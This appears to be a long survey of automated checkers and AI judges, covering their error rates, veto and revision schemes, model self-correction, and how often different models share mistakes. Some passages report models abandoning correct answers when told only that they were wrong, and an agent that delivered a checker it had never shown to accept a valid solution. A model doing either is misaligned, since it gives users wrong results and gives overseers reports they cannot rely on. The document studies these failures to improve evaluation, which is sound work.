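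The researchers also ran GPT-6 Astra separately under four conditions. In one of them, 75 of its 222 checker programs rejected every case, so they didn't distinguish valid solutions from invalid ones. The published averages imply that the other 147 accepted about 97% of valid solutions and rejected about 92% of invalid ones, for a normalised score of 89, compared with 59 for the whole set. So most of the 222 recognised errors well, with a slight bias towards accepting.

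This matters because the case for a veto relies on new attempts. The programs in that condition accepted 64% of valid solutions on average, but 76 of them accepted none of the valid solutions they saw. Even with unlimited attempts of the same kinds, a correct answer could therefore pass on at most 66% of the tasks. If the false rejections were random, at least one of five correct attempts would pass 99% of the time. Stroebl and colleagues were unsure whether checkers that reject every valid solution occur in practice, but they are common when models write the checkers.

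A checker that rejects everything will reject a known valid solution, so one such solution is enough to detect it. But nobody may have one before the task is done. On one retail task, Claude Opus 4.8 got around this by making the exchange the customer had asked for, recording the resulting state and basing its checking program on that. The program accepted all nine valid solutions. In another setup, where the same model couldn't run commands, it wrote down what it thought a correct exchange would look like, and the resulting program accepted none of the nine. Both programs rejected all eight invalid solutions.

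### A query missing from a list

One checker rejected every solution because its list of permitted tools left out a query that the task's instructions allowed. The task was to submit a bank customer's card application and record the reason for a closure. GPT-6 Astra, working in Claude Code, wrote the checker and used the list to catch solutions that made unrelated changes to the bank's records. The missing query looks up a customer's past disputes and only reads information, so it could not alter the records.

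All nine valid solutions in the hidden test happened to use the query. The program treated the query as an unsupported change and rejected all nine before running any to see whether the application had gone through.

The agent had tested its program on a sample solution it wrote to represent a correct answer, but that solution didn't include the query, so the test couldn't have found this fault. The test also never passed, because the agent had already used its 20 permitted runs in the bank environment, so the program couldn't replay the sample solution and returned "fail". The agent delivered the program anyway, acknowledging in its final message that it had not confirmed that a valid solution would pass.

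The researchers traced false rejections to an unjustified requirement in 16 of GPT-6 Astra's programs. They chose these programs to explain failures, so the sample doesn't show how common each cause is. In eight, including the bank program, no test with an intended correct solution had ever passed. In the other eight, the tests passed but used only solutions that the faulty requirement already allowed. One of these programs rejected any code change that touched a file named `__init__.py`, although that is an ordinary place for source code. The agent's sample fix was in another file and passed, but all four valid fixes in the hidden test were in an `__init__.py` file and failed. A second program by the same model protected only the test files. It accepted all four valid fixes and still rejected all ten invalid ones, so the `__init__.py` rule wasn't needed to reject them.

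Extra reasoning effort hardly changed GPT-6 Astra's scores on this benchmark. At high effort, the agent used up its permitted runs far more often, which left fewer runs for testing the finished program. In one setup, it used them all in 77 of 127 tasks, compared with 4 at low effort.

More tests with invalid solutions wouldn't have helped either. If an invalid solution to the bank task included the dispute query, the program would correctly reject it, but for the wrong reason. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), which gives judges deliberately incomplete records, therefore scores the reason for each flag as well as the flag itself.

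### Five checkers on the same citations

A checker's strictness also affects what studies report about AI systems. Goo and colleagues ran five checkers on the same answers with citations. The most lenient called about 3% of the citations unsupported, and the strictest called 14% to 18% unsupported, depending on which system wrote the answers. They also tested the checkers on 208 human-labelled pairs of scientific claims and passages.

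| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected | Normalised balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 54% | 43 |
| OpenScholar's own check | 50% | 92% | 41 |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% | 38 |
| RAGAS | 30% | 96% | 26 |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 25% | 97% | 22 |

Since the strict checkers reject most supported claims in this test, Goo and colleagues conclude that much of the rise from 3% to 18% is false rejection. They are very likely right, but we can't calculate the true rate from the table. With the error rates shown there, DeBERTa would reject at least 75% of any set of citations, yet it rejected less than a fifth of the real ones. The real citations, which nobody has labelled by hand, must be much easier to judge than the test pairs.

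Three of the checkers give a score, so they can be compared without their thresholds. The usual measure is the chance that a supported claim gets a higher score than an unsupported one. It was practically the same for all three, at 0.88 for AttrScore, 0.87 for GPT-4o and 0.90 for DeBERTa. DeBERTa's poor balanced accuracy therefore comes from its threshold, and a team could fix much of it by moving the threshold.

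Checkers also differ in which citations they flag. On 300 real citations, AttrScore flagged 13, GPT-4o flagged 20 and DeBERTa flagged 53. If they differed only in strictness, the stricter checker in each pair would have flagged every citation that the more lenient one did. But the published agreement figures imply that AttrScore and GPT-4o shared only 5 flags, AttrScore and DeBERTa shared 9, and GPT-4o and DeBERTa shared 11. Two checkers that are equally good on average can therefore send reviewers to largely different citations.

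For each type of verdict, Goo and colleagues measure agreement as twice the number of citations to which both checkers gave that verdict, divided by the total number of times the two checkers gave it. This index was 0.27 to 0.30 for flags and 0.90 to 0.96 for "supported" verdicts. Two checkers that flagged 13 and 20 of the 300 citations at random would still score about 0.94 for "supported", because both would pass nearly everything, so the agreement on flags is more informative. It is well above chance, since AttrScore and GPT-4o shared five flags and random flagging would give them about one, but it is too low to treat either checker's list as the list of bad citations.

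The catch rate also depends on which errors a test contains. Goo and colleagues set AttrScore's threshold so that it caught 90% of one set of wrong citations, in which the passage came from the right paper but the wrong part of it. At that threshold, it caught 37% of a harder set, in which people had judged that a passage on the right topic didn't support the claim. To catch 90% of the harder set, AttrScore would have had to flag about 46% of all citations in real use. The harder set had only 71 examples and was harder than most real errors, so the catch rate on real errors probably lies between 37% and 90%.

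### Checkers that accept too much

Other checkers lean the opposite way. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, brought together 58 studies of the automatic checkers that score answers when developers train language models. Three of the checkers they cover show how widely the error rates vary:

| Checker | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Normalised balanced accuracy |
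|---|---|---|---|
| Rule that matches answers, MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 90 |
| Language model, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | 2.0% | 39.2% | 59 |

The last two checkers, the reward model and the language model, have similar scores but opposite faults. The reward model accepts few wrong answers, so it could be acceptable as a veto if its false rejections don't all fall on the same questions. For the language model, the limit that Stroebl and colleagues describe would be severe. With a generator that is right 30% of the time, 52% of the answers the language model accepts would be correct, compared with 93% for the reward model. This comparison is rough, because researchers made the wrong answers in the reward model's test by corrupting correct ones, and such errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.

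Judges that score answers against a list of criteria also mostly err by accepting. One weak judge had 19.8% false acceptances and 4.4% false rejections on science questions, measured against a panel of stronger models.

A single checker can both miss errors and reject correct answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier, working without a reference answer, that rejected 68% of a weak generator's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong generator's. It also rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of the problems but only 0.6% to the easiest quarter. Such a checker seems to judge answers partly by how plausible they look, so it passes fluent mistakes and rejects correct answers to difficult problems.

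### What decides the direction

Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a checker errs towards accepting or rejecting depends more on what it tests and who built it than on whether it is a rule, a test suite or a language model. Rules that compare an answer with a reference mostly err by rejecting correct answers. When they accept an answer, they are right at least 99% of the time, but on average they accept only 86% to 93% of correct mathematics answers and 35% to 58% of correct answers to general science questions, where the same answer can be written in more ways. Small differences in settings also matter. Four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference.

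Unit tests mostly accept, but when language models wrote tests for repaired code, 62% of those tests were defective and rejected the reference repair.

In most of these cases, the kind of error seems to depend on what the checker was written to look for. A checker that describes a right answer will reject right answers its author didn't think of, such as a number in an unexpected format or a solution that uses the dispute query, while one that looks for particular faults will miss any others. A language model that reads an answer without such a description may err in either direction, depending more on the threshold, the prompt and how hard the question is. This explanation is an inference from scattered studies with different models and tasks, so a team can use it to guess which error to look for first, but should still measure both.

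### Figures that an evaluation should report

Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both error rates, with their uncertainty, on the outputs of the model being checked, along with the checker's exact version and settings. The other studies suggest several additions:

- **Both rates, before any summary score.** Normalised balanced accuracy is useful for spotting a checker that always gives the same verdict, but it hides the direction of error.
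- **The number of tasks on which the checker accepted no correct output.** This shows whether another attempt can help.
- **The share of cases without a verdict, and how the score counts them.**
- **Results at several thresholds, if the checker gives scores.** Two checkers can then be compared at the same catch rate, which separates sensitivity from strictness.
- **Where the test cases came from.** Correct outputs should include valid alternatives to the reference, and wrong ones should resemble the errors that the generator really makes.
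- **The share of outputs that are wrong in actual use.** The precision of the flags depends on it.
- **How often a justified rejection gave the right reason.** A critic's comment is of little use if it points to the wrong line.

All of these figures should be reported with their sample sizes. The 37% catch rate on hard citations comes from 71 examples and has a 95% confidence interval of 26% to 48%.

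## What happens to an answer after it is rejected

A rejection stops an error but doesn't supply the right answer. If the output is a list of claims, deleting the bad one may be enough. But a programmer who asked for a bug fix still needs one, so many systems send the rejected answer and the checker's objection back to the generator for revision. The checker's value then depends on how the generator uses the objection.

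### Four possible outcomes

After a rejection, the generator may correct a wrong answer (a repair), make a correct answer wrong (damage), or replace one wrong answer with another (a miscorrection). It may also return the same answer, which leaves the error in place if the rejection was right and does no harm if the rejection was wrong.

Only repairs and damage change accuracy. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, give a formula for the error rate after revision:

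e(1 − cr) + (1 − e)fd

Here e is the share of answers that were initially wrong, c is the catch rate, and r is the chance that the generator repairs a caught error. The checker rejects a share f of correct answers, and d is the chance that the generator then damages such an answer.

The checker from the earlier examples catches 80% of false claims and wrongly rejects 10% of true ones. Suppose the generator repairs half of the caught errors and damages a tenth of the wrongly rejected claims. If 100 of 1,000 claims are false, revision repairs 40 and damages 9, which leaves 69 errors. A veto would leave only 20 errors but remove 170 claims.

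If only 20 of the 1,000 claims are false, revision repairs 8 and damages about 10, so the output gets slightly worse. An automatic revision step can therefore become harmful as generators improve, just as flags can stop being worth reading.

### Models that review their own answers

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) give the best-known warning about revision in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They asked a model to answer a question, look for problems in its answer, and answer again, for up to two rounds. In one version, the model had no outside information. In the other, the system compared each answer with the correct one and stopped once they matched.

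| Model and questions | First answer | Self-review alone | Stopping at the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |

The stop signal contained no information about what was wrong with an answer. It helped because the model never had to reconsider a correct answer, so it couldn't change one to a wrong answer. Huang and colleagues showed that some earlier reports of successful self-correction had depended on this signal, which a system in real use rarely has. They concluded that the models couldn't judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

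Newer models do better, though not on everything. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on several kinds of task, again without outside information. The largest gains came on a logic puzzle in which the model must set each variable to true or false so that a long list of conditions holds, a task where solutions are hard to find but simple to check. Self-review removed about two thirds of the errors on average, and no model changed more than 2.1% of the answers from right to wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected nearly three quarters of its wrong solutions and spoiled none of its right ones.

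On multiple-choice reasoning questions, the same model corrected 20% of its wrong answers but changed 38% of its correct answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy fell from 35% to 34.5%. On a set of expert-level questions, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite changed about half of its correct answers to wrong ones, yet its accuracy rose from 16.5% to 23.5% because it had few correct answers to lose. Its revisions look more like new guesses than corrections.

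Self-review also can't supply a fact the model never learned. When Polat and colleagues had four recent models criticise their own answers about the formation energies of materials, the models corrected 35 wrong answers but made 55 correct ones wrong. The "cannot" in the title of the 2023 paper is now too strong, since models often correct themselves when an answer is easy to check. The warning still holds for questions of fact and for reasoning that is hard to check.

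### Changing the answer without correcting it

Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, split revision into two steps. The model first either keeps the answer it was given or departs from it, and if it departs, it then generates a new one. They measured both steps in 14 combinations of model, question set and method. In some, a model reviewed its own answer, and in others, three copies of a model debated for five rounds.

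In the debates, models changed between 1% and 21% of answers. Most of the new answers were wrong, from 53% for Gemini 2.5 Flash on graduate-level science questions to 94% for a very small Llama model on school mathematics.

No checker flagged anything in these experiments. The researchers counted the first step, "detection", as having occurred whenever the final answer differed from the previous one, which can also happen because of a slip or random variation. The 53% to 94% range is therefore the share of changed answers that were wrong, which is not quite the failure rate after a justified rejection.

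Revising can raise accuracy even when most revised answers are wrong, because replacing one wrong answer with another leaves accuracy unchanged. Accuracy rises whenever revisions fix more wrong answers than they spoil right ones. When copies of GPT-4.1 debated competition mathematics problems, 84% of the changed answers were wrong, yet accuracy rose from 37% to 45%, perhaps partly through agreement among the copies. Nilayam and colleagues argue that extra rounds can't improve accuracy while most revisions are wrong, but this doesn't follow.

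How often a change replaces a correct answer is therefore the important number, and the paper probably understates it. Nilayam and colleagues report that under 2% of all changes were to correct answers. But when GPT-4.1 reviewed its own answers to the science questions, it changed 22% of them, and about a third of the new answers were right. If almost none of the replaced answers had been correct, accuracy should have risen by about 7 points. It fell by 2, so roughly two fifths of the changes must have replaced correct answers, unless unreadable answers explain part of the gap.

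### One set of answers, three reviewers

Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, tracked what happened after each rejection. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted 100 olympiad mathematics problems once each and got 52 right. Three models then reviewed all 100 solutions without seeing the correct answers: Gemini itself, gpt-oss-20b, which is from another model family, and Llama 3.1 8B, which can solve almost none of these problems. When a reviewer rejected a solution, Gemini saw the critique and revised the solution once.

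| | Self-review | Other family | Weak model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 41 of 48 (85%) | 27 of 48 (56%) | 2 of 48 (4%) |
| Correct answers rejected | 18 of 52 (35%) | 1 of 52 (2%) | 0 of 52 |
| Repaired | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Damaged | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, changed to another wrong answer | 23 | 12 | 0 |
| Wrong, unchanged | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Correct, unchanged | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| Final accuracy | 58% | 64% | 52% |

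Self-review caught the most errors, but its gain of 6 points could easily be due to chance. The reviewer from the other model family caught fewer errors but brought a clear gain of 12 points. The weak reviewer made no difference to the results but doubled the text the system had to process.

Of the 59 rejections in self-review, 18 were of correct answers. Gemini ignored 15 of those critiques and kept its answer, but the three times it complied, the answer became wrong. In one case the reviewer objected to the correct answer, 17, by citing an irrelevant theorem about circles, and Gemini changed it to 7. The damage was limited to three answers because Gemini ignored most of the mistaken critiques. Had it complied all 18 times and still corrected the same nine wrong answers, accuracy would have fallen to 43%, below the 52% it reached without any review.

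The best reviewer also depends on what follows the rejection. If the system had withheld every rejected answer, the self-reviewer would have left 41 answers (83% correct) and the other reviewer 72 (71% correct). The self-reviewer could therefore be the better choice for a system that withholds rejected answers to keep errors out. It is the worse choice when the system sends rejected answers back for revision, because it rejects many correct answers, which revision could make wrong.

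Tanveer calls the study a pilot. It used one generator, one round of revision and only problems with numerical answers. The difference between 58% and 64% is not statistically significant. The successful reviewer differed from the self-reviewer in both ability and model family, so the study can't separate the effects of the two, which matters for judging whether a second model is an independent check. The reviewers also saw only the last 2,000 characters of long solutions.

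Sixteen of the 100 reviews by the reviewer from the other family broke off at a usage limit, and the system counted them as acceptances. A fail-closed design would not have accepted them. Tanveer points out that this can only have lowered the measured catch rate. But it may also have hidden some false rejections, so the 2% false-rejection rate is probably less certain than the catch rate.

### Obeying a wrong critique, ignoring a right one

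When a question has only one right answer, changing a correct answer always makes it wrong. Suppose a generator changes its answer after every rejection and corrects a share r of the wrong answers it changes. Revision then raises accuracy only if the checker's precision, the share of rejected answers that are actually wrong, is above 1/(1 + r).

In Tanveer's experiment, 9 of the 32 wrong answers that changed after self-review (28%) became correct. At that repair rate, if the generator changes every rejected answer, the checker must be right in 78% of its rejections to avoid lowering accuracy. Self-review was right in 69%. After critiques from the other model family, half of the changed wrong answers became correct, which lowered the required precision to 67%. That reviewer's precision was 96%. If the generator corrected every wrong answer that was rejected, the checker would need to be right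 in only slightly more than half of its rejections.

Many models too readily accept a verdict that comes without an explanation. In *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, a 2026 paper on causal reasoning, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.2 each abandoned about 30% of their correct answers when told only that they were "incorrect". When the verdict came with a critique, GPT-4 Turbo abandoned 6% and GPT-5.2 abandoned 14%. Neither model abandoned any when given a critique that didn't state that the answer was wrong. This is probably because a model can check a specific objection against its own work, but can only accept or ignore a bare "incorrect".

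*Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) reports similar behavior in a chemistry-trained model. When told that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was, the model gave up 22% to 32% of its correct answers, depending on its stage of training, and fixed only about 6% of its wrong ones.

Stubbornness also has a drawback. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of organising copies of one model on 4,181 competition problems. One was a pipeline, in which a reviewer sent its critique to the copy solving the problem. The other was a shared discussion, in which three copies saw the same draft and all had to approve it.

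| | Pipeline | Shared discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's warnings that were right | 86% | 64% |
| Useful critiques that changed the answer | 34% | 94% |
| Reviewer-guided repair rate | 5% | 29% |
| Final accuracy | 85% | 89% |

The pipeline had the more precise reviewer, but its solver mostly ignored the critiques. Requiring the solver to acknowledge each critique in writing lowered accuracy, while inserting the critique directly into the solver's working text helped somewhat. Yang and colleagues don't claim that ignored critiques explain the whole gap in accuracy, because the two designs also differ in what information each component sees and which one approves the result.

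It isn't clear why models resist good feedback. *Feedback Friction* (2025) tested several explanations, including overconfidence and unfamiliar subject matter, but none accounted for it. One cause may be that the rejected text stays in the model's context. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), after a call to a software tool failed, agents running on small models repeated it exactly in 19% of cases. Before the failure, they never chose that call first. Most of the effect came from having the failed call in context, whatever the error message said.

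### When the checker supplies the missing fact

Polat and colleagues built a checker that uses a public database to look up each checkable claim in the generator's answer, such as a drug's formula. If the values disagree, the checker sends back the database value and asks for a correction. It therefore does more than reject the answer, although the generator still writes the new one.

When the checker flagged a real error, the models repaired it 80% to 97% of the time, depending on the kind of claim. The error rate for molecular formulas fell from 22% to 4%. Qwen3-235B, the weakest of the four main models on these formulas, improved from 46% wrong to 1%, while GPT-5.5 had almost no errors to repair.

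The gain depended mainly on how many errors the checker caught. It caught 82% of the wrong formulas but only 19% of the wrong formation energies, and the error rate for formation energies fell from 31% to just 24%. A checker can miss errors for trivial reasons. Claude Haiku 4.5 got half its formulas wrong, and the checker helped with almost none of them because the model wrote the numbers as subscripts that the program couldn't read.

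To catch more of the wrong formation energies, the researchers added a second detector, which asked the model the same question several times and flagged the answer if the results disagreed. The catch rate rose to about 94%, but accuracy didn't improve. This detector had no reference value to supply, and only 46% of the flagged answers were correct after the model tried again.

That 46% covers all flagged answers, including those that were right before the flag, so it is not directly comparable with the 80% to 97%. Only 28% of the detector's flags were justified. If both figures describe the same flags, 72 of every 100 flagged answers were correct before the second attempt and only 46 were correct after it. The second attempts would then have made at least 26 correct answers wrong, which is worse than a low repair rate.

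Giving the generator a reference value also limits the harm from false flags. When the researchers ran the database checker over the original formulas, only about half of its flags were right. Yet the correction step fixed 86 answers and broke 6, presumably because a generator that receives the right value after a false flag can repeat it.

However, the value a checker sends back has to be the right one for the question. The database held calculated values for the band gap, a property that governs how a material conducts electricity, and these run well below the measured values. The models mostly gave measured values. A simple comparison with the database flagged 116 answers as errors, but 107 of them were correct. Sending back the database's figures would have pushed the generator to replace good answers with worse ones.

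Correcting the facts in an answer may not correct its conclusion. On 52 tasks where the final answer depended on a formula or an energy, correcting those facts left accuracy roughly unchanged, at 80% compared with 83% before. The models still had to do arithmetic that nobody checked, and rewriting made some correct answers wrong. Accuracy rose to 90% when the checker also calculated and supplied the final quantity.

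### Error messages and failed tests

Programs can produce useful evidence without having the correct answer. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied ten agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. In one task, an agent had to complete a machine-checked proof that n + m equals m + n. The proof assistant rejected its first version, identified the failing line and showed the two expressions that didn't match. The agent saw that it had misapplied an assumption, rewrote that step, and the proof passed.

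The researchers found when each agent first had a complete solution, recreated the computer's state at that moment and ran the official tests on it. They could then compare the results of the agent's own checks with the official results.

| Agent | Wrong solutions caught | Caught errors repaired | Accuracy of first solution | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70% | 24% | 12% | 27% |
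| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 71% | 31% | 25% | 45% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50% | 75% | 49% | 79% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54% | 76% | 45% | 79% |
| Average of all ten | 61% | 49% | 32% | 57% |

On average, the agents caught and repaired only about 30% of their wrong first solutions. These repairs still accounted for most of a 25-point rise in accuracy, because so many first solutions were wrong and the warnings were right 93% of the time. Passes were much less reliable than warnings, since only 52% of the solutions that passed an agent's own checks were correct.

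The weaker agents caught a larger share of their errors, perhaps because those errors were more obvious, but repaired far fewer. Final accuracy correlated almost perfectly with the repair rate across the ten agents. This doesn't prove that repair was the cause, because an agent that is good at the tasks will also be good at fixing its mistakes. Language models judged where each first solution was complete and what the checks had found, and they were right 77% to 87% of the time on a sample that people had reviewed.

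Models can be trained to repair solutions. Luo and colleagues let a small model finish its first solution, then had a stronger model take over, check the work and fix it. After training on these continuations, three small models solved 10 to 17 percentage points more of the tasks.

Very small models may gain nothing from evidence of what went wrong. In *Falsification, Not Exposure*, İşcan (2026) took 290 cases in which eight attempts at a short programming task had all failed, and gave the models four more attempts under different conditions. The models solved 26 cases when they started afresh, 8 when they were shown their failed program, and 26 when they were also given facts about what had gone wrong when it ran. The facts only made up for the harm of showing the failed code. These models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about agents like GPT-5.5, but it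 shows why a test of feedback should include fresh attempts as a comparison.

### Checks after every handoff

A rejection is also easier to act on before other work depends on the error. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a chain of four agents that answers questions about company accounts. The first extracts figures, the second calculates with them, the third writes a report and the fourth reviews it. The researchers planted 346 wrong figures after the first step. In their illustration, Boeing's costs are changed from $63.1 billion to $71.2 billion, the second agent calculates an 8.3% rise from the wrong figure, and the third attributes the rise to supply problems.

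Without any check, 60.7% of the wrong figures survived to the final report, and with a check at the end, 58.4% did. When the same program checked the figures after every handoff, only 16.2% survived. Nearly all the benefit came from the check straight after extraction, which caught 75% of the planted errors. The two later checks raised the total to 77%.

Singh and Pawar attribute the difference to timing alone, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The early checks passed a correction on to the next agent, while the final check could find an error but not trigger a revision, because no agent came after it. A system that sent a failed report back to the first agent might do much better than 58.4%, but it would have to repeat the work.

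However, the timing of a check does matter in itself. In a separate experiment, a program that compared figures with the source documents could detect 92% of the planted errors straight after extraction, but only 67% in the final text. GPT-4o's detection rate, without the documents, fell from 72% to 51%. Once an agent has turned a figure into a percentage and the percentage into a narrative, the text may no longer contain the original number to look up.

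The early checks didn't always lead to a repair either. In 87 of 266 catches, the wrong figure disappeared but the right one never replaced it, even though the check had supplied it. Catches led to repairs more often in the chemistry study, perhaps because the model there had to answer a direct question about the disputed value, while here an agent working on another task had to notice a correction in its input.

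### When a bare rejection is enough

Sometimes the rejected output doesn't need a replacement. A reference list is still useful after a checker removes a fabricated entry, and so is a code review after a filter removes a doubtful comment.

A bare rejection also gives the generator more information when there are few possible answers. For a yes-or-no question, a reliable "wrong" reveals the answer, whereas ruling out one molecular formula leaves countless others. Huang and colleagues used common-sense questions with five options each. If GPT-3.5 had guessed at random among the options it hadn't yet tried, two further attempts would have raised its accuracy from 75.8% to about 88%. Its actual accuracy with the stop signal was 89.7%, so the model's reasoning about its mistakes may have added very little.

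For open-ended answers, rejection without explanation can work if the verdict is reliable and the generator has a fair chance of finding the right answer on another attempt. In the study by Yang and colleagues, a single model first solved 57% of the competition problems. An evaluator with the reference answers then marked its failures, and retries raised the score to 79%, with far less computation than either team of models used. Proof checkers and good test suites can do the evaluator's job in practice. If the checker sometimes passes wrong answers, the limit on resampling from scratch applies here too.

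When an output has to meet many requirements, the checker needs to identify which ones the generator missed, not just return "fail". Even detailed feedback may not be enough. *Seq@K* (2026) found that some revisions changed parts nobody had questioned and left the fault in place, while others addressed every point in the feedback but broke a requirement the earlier version had met. A checker should therefore test the whole output again after each revision.

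If the generator lacks the relevant fact, asking it again mostly produces new guesses. When Polat and colleagues sampled eight answers about a rare compound from the same model, the answers typically conflicted and none was right. The system then has to look the fact up or tell the user that it has no verified answer.

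## Whether one AI model can check another independently

A model that reviews its own answer may miss an error for the same reason it made the error. Many systems therefore add a second reviewer or a panel. In Tanveer's experiment, a reviewer from another model family led to more repairs than self-review did, though the two reviewers also differed in ability. A second checker adds less the more often it misses the same errors as the first.

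### How errors and vetoes combine

Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of wrong outputs. If their misses are independent, both miss only 4% (0.2 × 0.2). If they miss exactly the same errors, both miss 20% and the second checker adds nothing. Between these extremes, the share that both miss is

m² + ρm(1 − m)

where m is the share that each checker misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 for independent misses and 1 for identical ones. With ρ = 0.5, both checkers miss 12%. The second checker catches 80% of all errors, but only 40% of those that got past the first.

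Independence increases false rejections when any one checker can veto an output. Three checkers that each wrongly reject 10% of correct outputs will together reject 27% of them if their mistakes are independent (1 − 0.9³), but only 10% if they all reject the same ones. The table gives the results for three independent checkers that each catch 80% of errors and wrongly reject 10% of correct outputs.

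| Rule | Wrong outputs rejected | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One checker alone | 80% | 10% |
| Any of the three can veto | 99.2% | 27.1% |
| The majority decides | 89.6% | 2.8% |
| All three must reject | 51.2% | 0.1% |

If the three checkers made identical errors, every row would read 80% and 10%.

A combined veto is most useful when the generator can try again. If the generator is right 30% of the time, 66% of the answers that one checker accepts are correct, compared with 97.5% of those a panel with vetoes accepts. The expected number of attempts rises only from 2.4 to 4.5. If a rejection is final, the same panel discards more than a quarter of the correct outputs.

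Huang, Tang and colleagues tested this kind of veto on mathematical proofs in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (2025). In their most efficient version, a model checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and the system rejects the proof if any check finds a flaw. With GPT-5-mini, this raised the share of wrong proofs caught from about 66% to 82%, but lowered the share of correct proofs accepted from 92% to 85%. Taking a majority vote over repeated checks made almost no difference.

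A single check of the whole proof wrongly rejected 8% of correct proofs. This version of the system uses up to seven checks. Seven independent checks with that error rate would together have rejected about 45% of correct proofs, but the system rejected only 15%. This suggests that false rejections also tend to coincide, although the comparison is rough because most of the checks read only part of the proof.

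Some of the rejections counted as false were justified. The researchers read 20 cases in which GPT-5 had rejected a proof that the human graders had marked correct. GPT-5 had found a critical error in nine cases and a minor one in another nine, and its objection was baseless in only two. For the small model Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 objections were baseless. Giving every checker a veto therefore causes fewer bad rejections than the benchmark suggests when the models are strong, but weak models mostly add bad rejections.

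### How often different models make the same mistakes

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often AI judges err together when they choose the better of two responses. They made ten judges from five small open models, each with two different prompts. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

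n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This gives about 3.5 for ten judges. The figure measures how much statistical evidence the votes contain. It doesn't mean that three or four of the judges would do as well as all ten.

Stronger models shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, and each was right on 91% to 93% of the pairs. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and two of them were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. Two independent judges with error rates of about 8% would both be wrong on 0.6% of pairs, so two of these models were both wrong on about 5%. By the formula, the three models provide as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

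Some of this correlation may come from wrong labels, because if three good judges contradict a mistaken label, all three count as wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing up to 10% of the labels barely affected the correlation for the ten weaker judges. But those judges were already wrong on more than a third of the pairs, so the test is weak evidence about judges that are wrong on only 8%.

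Choosing models from different companies made little difference. The average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different providers and 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. It was only 0.07 between a leading model and a small open one, but the small models made many more errors, so adding them helps only if the benefit of their independence outweighs those errors. On the main set of pairs, a majority vote of eleven mixed judges was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second set, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

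Changing the type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models and found that the two types largely made the same errors. Still, a different model sometimes catches a serious mistake. In *Viva La Vida* (2026), a Gemini-based verifier approved three attempted proofs of an open problem, but a GPT verifier rejected all three.

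### Copies of the same model

Two answers share more errors when they come from the same model than when they come from different models. In *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026), models had to click on items in an image, and a second call to the same model repeated 64% to 83% of its errors. A system can flag an answer when a second answer disagrees with it. This caught 4 of GPT-6.1's 23 errors when the second answer also came from GPT-6.1, and 14 when it came from a different model.

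Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested reviewers on 150 errors planted in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by Opus together found 64 of the errors, while one by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85. The two reviews in the mixed pair found 56 and 64 errors individually, so independent reviewers with those catch rates would have found about 96 between them.

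Part of the gain may come from GPT-5.4's ability as a reviewer. On the 29 texts where the comparison was possible, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, but the difference isn't significant. Reviews by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model from a third company, were no better than reviews by Opus. The scoring may also have undercounted the errors Opus found, because a program matched keywords against Korean descriptions and most of the Opus reviews in that run were in English.

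Giving copies of a model different roles doesn't make them independent. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) used three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat to judge whether a text supports a claim. One copy, the skeptic, looked for contradictions and missing support. Another, the advocate, accepted paraphrases and direct inferences. The third, the domain expert, checked that the evidence covered every name, quantity and part of the claim. Each copy gave a verdict, read the others' arguments and could then change its verdict. A fixed program combined the final verdicts.

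The skeptic had a veto, but the program checked for a majority before applying it. If the advocate and the expert both called a claim supported, the program accepted it even if the skeptic objected. Three votes of "supported" or "not supported" always produce a majority, so the veto could matter only when at least one copy gave neither verdict.

The advocate and the expert also tended to be wrong about the same claims, with a correlation between their errors of 0.67 to 0.93 across six sets of claims. On two of the sets, the skeptic's errors were much less correlated with the advocate's (0.29 and 0.38), but the other two copies could still outvote the skeptic.

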